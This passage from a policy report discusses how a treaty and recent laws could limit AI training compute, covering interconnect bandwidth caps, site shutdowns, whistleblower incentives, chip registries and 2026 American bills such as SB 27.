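The treaty would also allow limits on the links between chips, so that a data centre could run finished models but not train large ones. A single Vera Rubin rack would need 33 years to complete the example run, so the regulator could leave the fast links inside racks alone and slow only the links between them. If each rack held one replica and had a 10 Gbit/s connection, every exchange of gradients would take almost an hour, compared with a normal step of 10 seconds. By contrast, serving users a million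 tokens per second, at 8 bytes each, would take less than 0.1 Gbit/s.

Low-communication training weakens this measure because it can work with a few gigabits per second or less. To prevent it, the regulator would have to set the limit only a little above what users' text requires. Reinforcement learning is even harder to restrict, because the chips that generate attempts have much the same traffic as chips serving the public. Inspectors would also have to check the cables regularly, because an owner could replace them.

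Shutting down a site requires no new technology. The treaty would require chips to be switched off whenever inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, and inspectors would then confirm that they stayed off. Large sites help a regulator most with shutdowns, because the regulator can stop 100,000 chips with one decision. A developer with a checkpoint elsewhere could still resume the run. Switching off chips at thousands of addresses would take either thousands of visits or remote controls that don't yet exist.

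### Whistleblowers, registries and accounts

Some measures work just as well when the chips are scattered, and splitting a run can make them more effective. Secret training needs technicians, and any of them might report it. The treaty would protect and reward those who did. By the earlier estimate, the example run needs about 17 technicians on one site and 84 on ten. If each had a 1 percent chance of reporting the run in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is

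$$1 - 0.99^{17} \approx 16\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - 0.99^{84} \approx 57\%$$

The 1 percent is an assumption, and the formula treats the technicians' decisions as independent. A government that threatened its workers could lower the chance at every site at once. But for any given level of loyalty, more sites mean more people who know.

The treaty would start its chip registry with the production of memory and processors, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor. Even a registry that covered 99 percent of the world's computing capacity would miss about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two example runs. The risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share, so the treaty would also require finding existing chips.

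Rahman also recommends forensic accounting. The example run's H100s would cost about $3.1 billion at the treaty's price of $500,000 for 16, and a company would find it hard to hide purchases that large from auditors and banks. A government with a secret budget would find it easier, so the treaty adds challenge inspections, in which one member demands access to a suspicious site.

### Laws and proposals in 2026

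Recent American laws mostly put duties on developers instead of clusters. Illinois followed California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with SB 315 in early 2026. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described all three as transparency laws and called for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that his proposal would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator.

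A draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in October would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

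David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had the opposite complaint. The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, and Sacks warned in a post that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He has a point about the threshold, because a well-funded start-up can afford 10^25 FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, that much computation costs about $14 million on H100s, and 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million.

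*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. It also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. To block a training run, the government has to learn of it before it ends, and a register of large clusters would help with that. A cluster at the executive order's limit could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The 2024 proposal would have required companies to report each quarter on their plans for the next six months, which would usually have been early enough.

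Two California bills from December 2026 go further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised a co-sponsor of one of them, SB 27, support both in *Analyzing SB 27*. SB 27 would limit the share of a company's computing power it may use for frontier research and development. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such work in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The spending condition addresses Sacks's objection about start-ups. Because the limit would apply to the whole company, a developer could not avoid it by dividing its chips among more sites.

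Enforcing the limit would be harder than counting chips. SB 27 covers experiments and the use of AI agents in research, but Rahman and Tajdari's classifier only distinguishes training from everything else. An agent that helps with research and one that serves a customer may use the same chips in the same way, so a regulator would need the company's own records to tell them apart.
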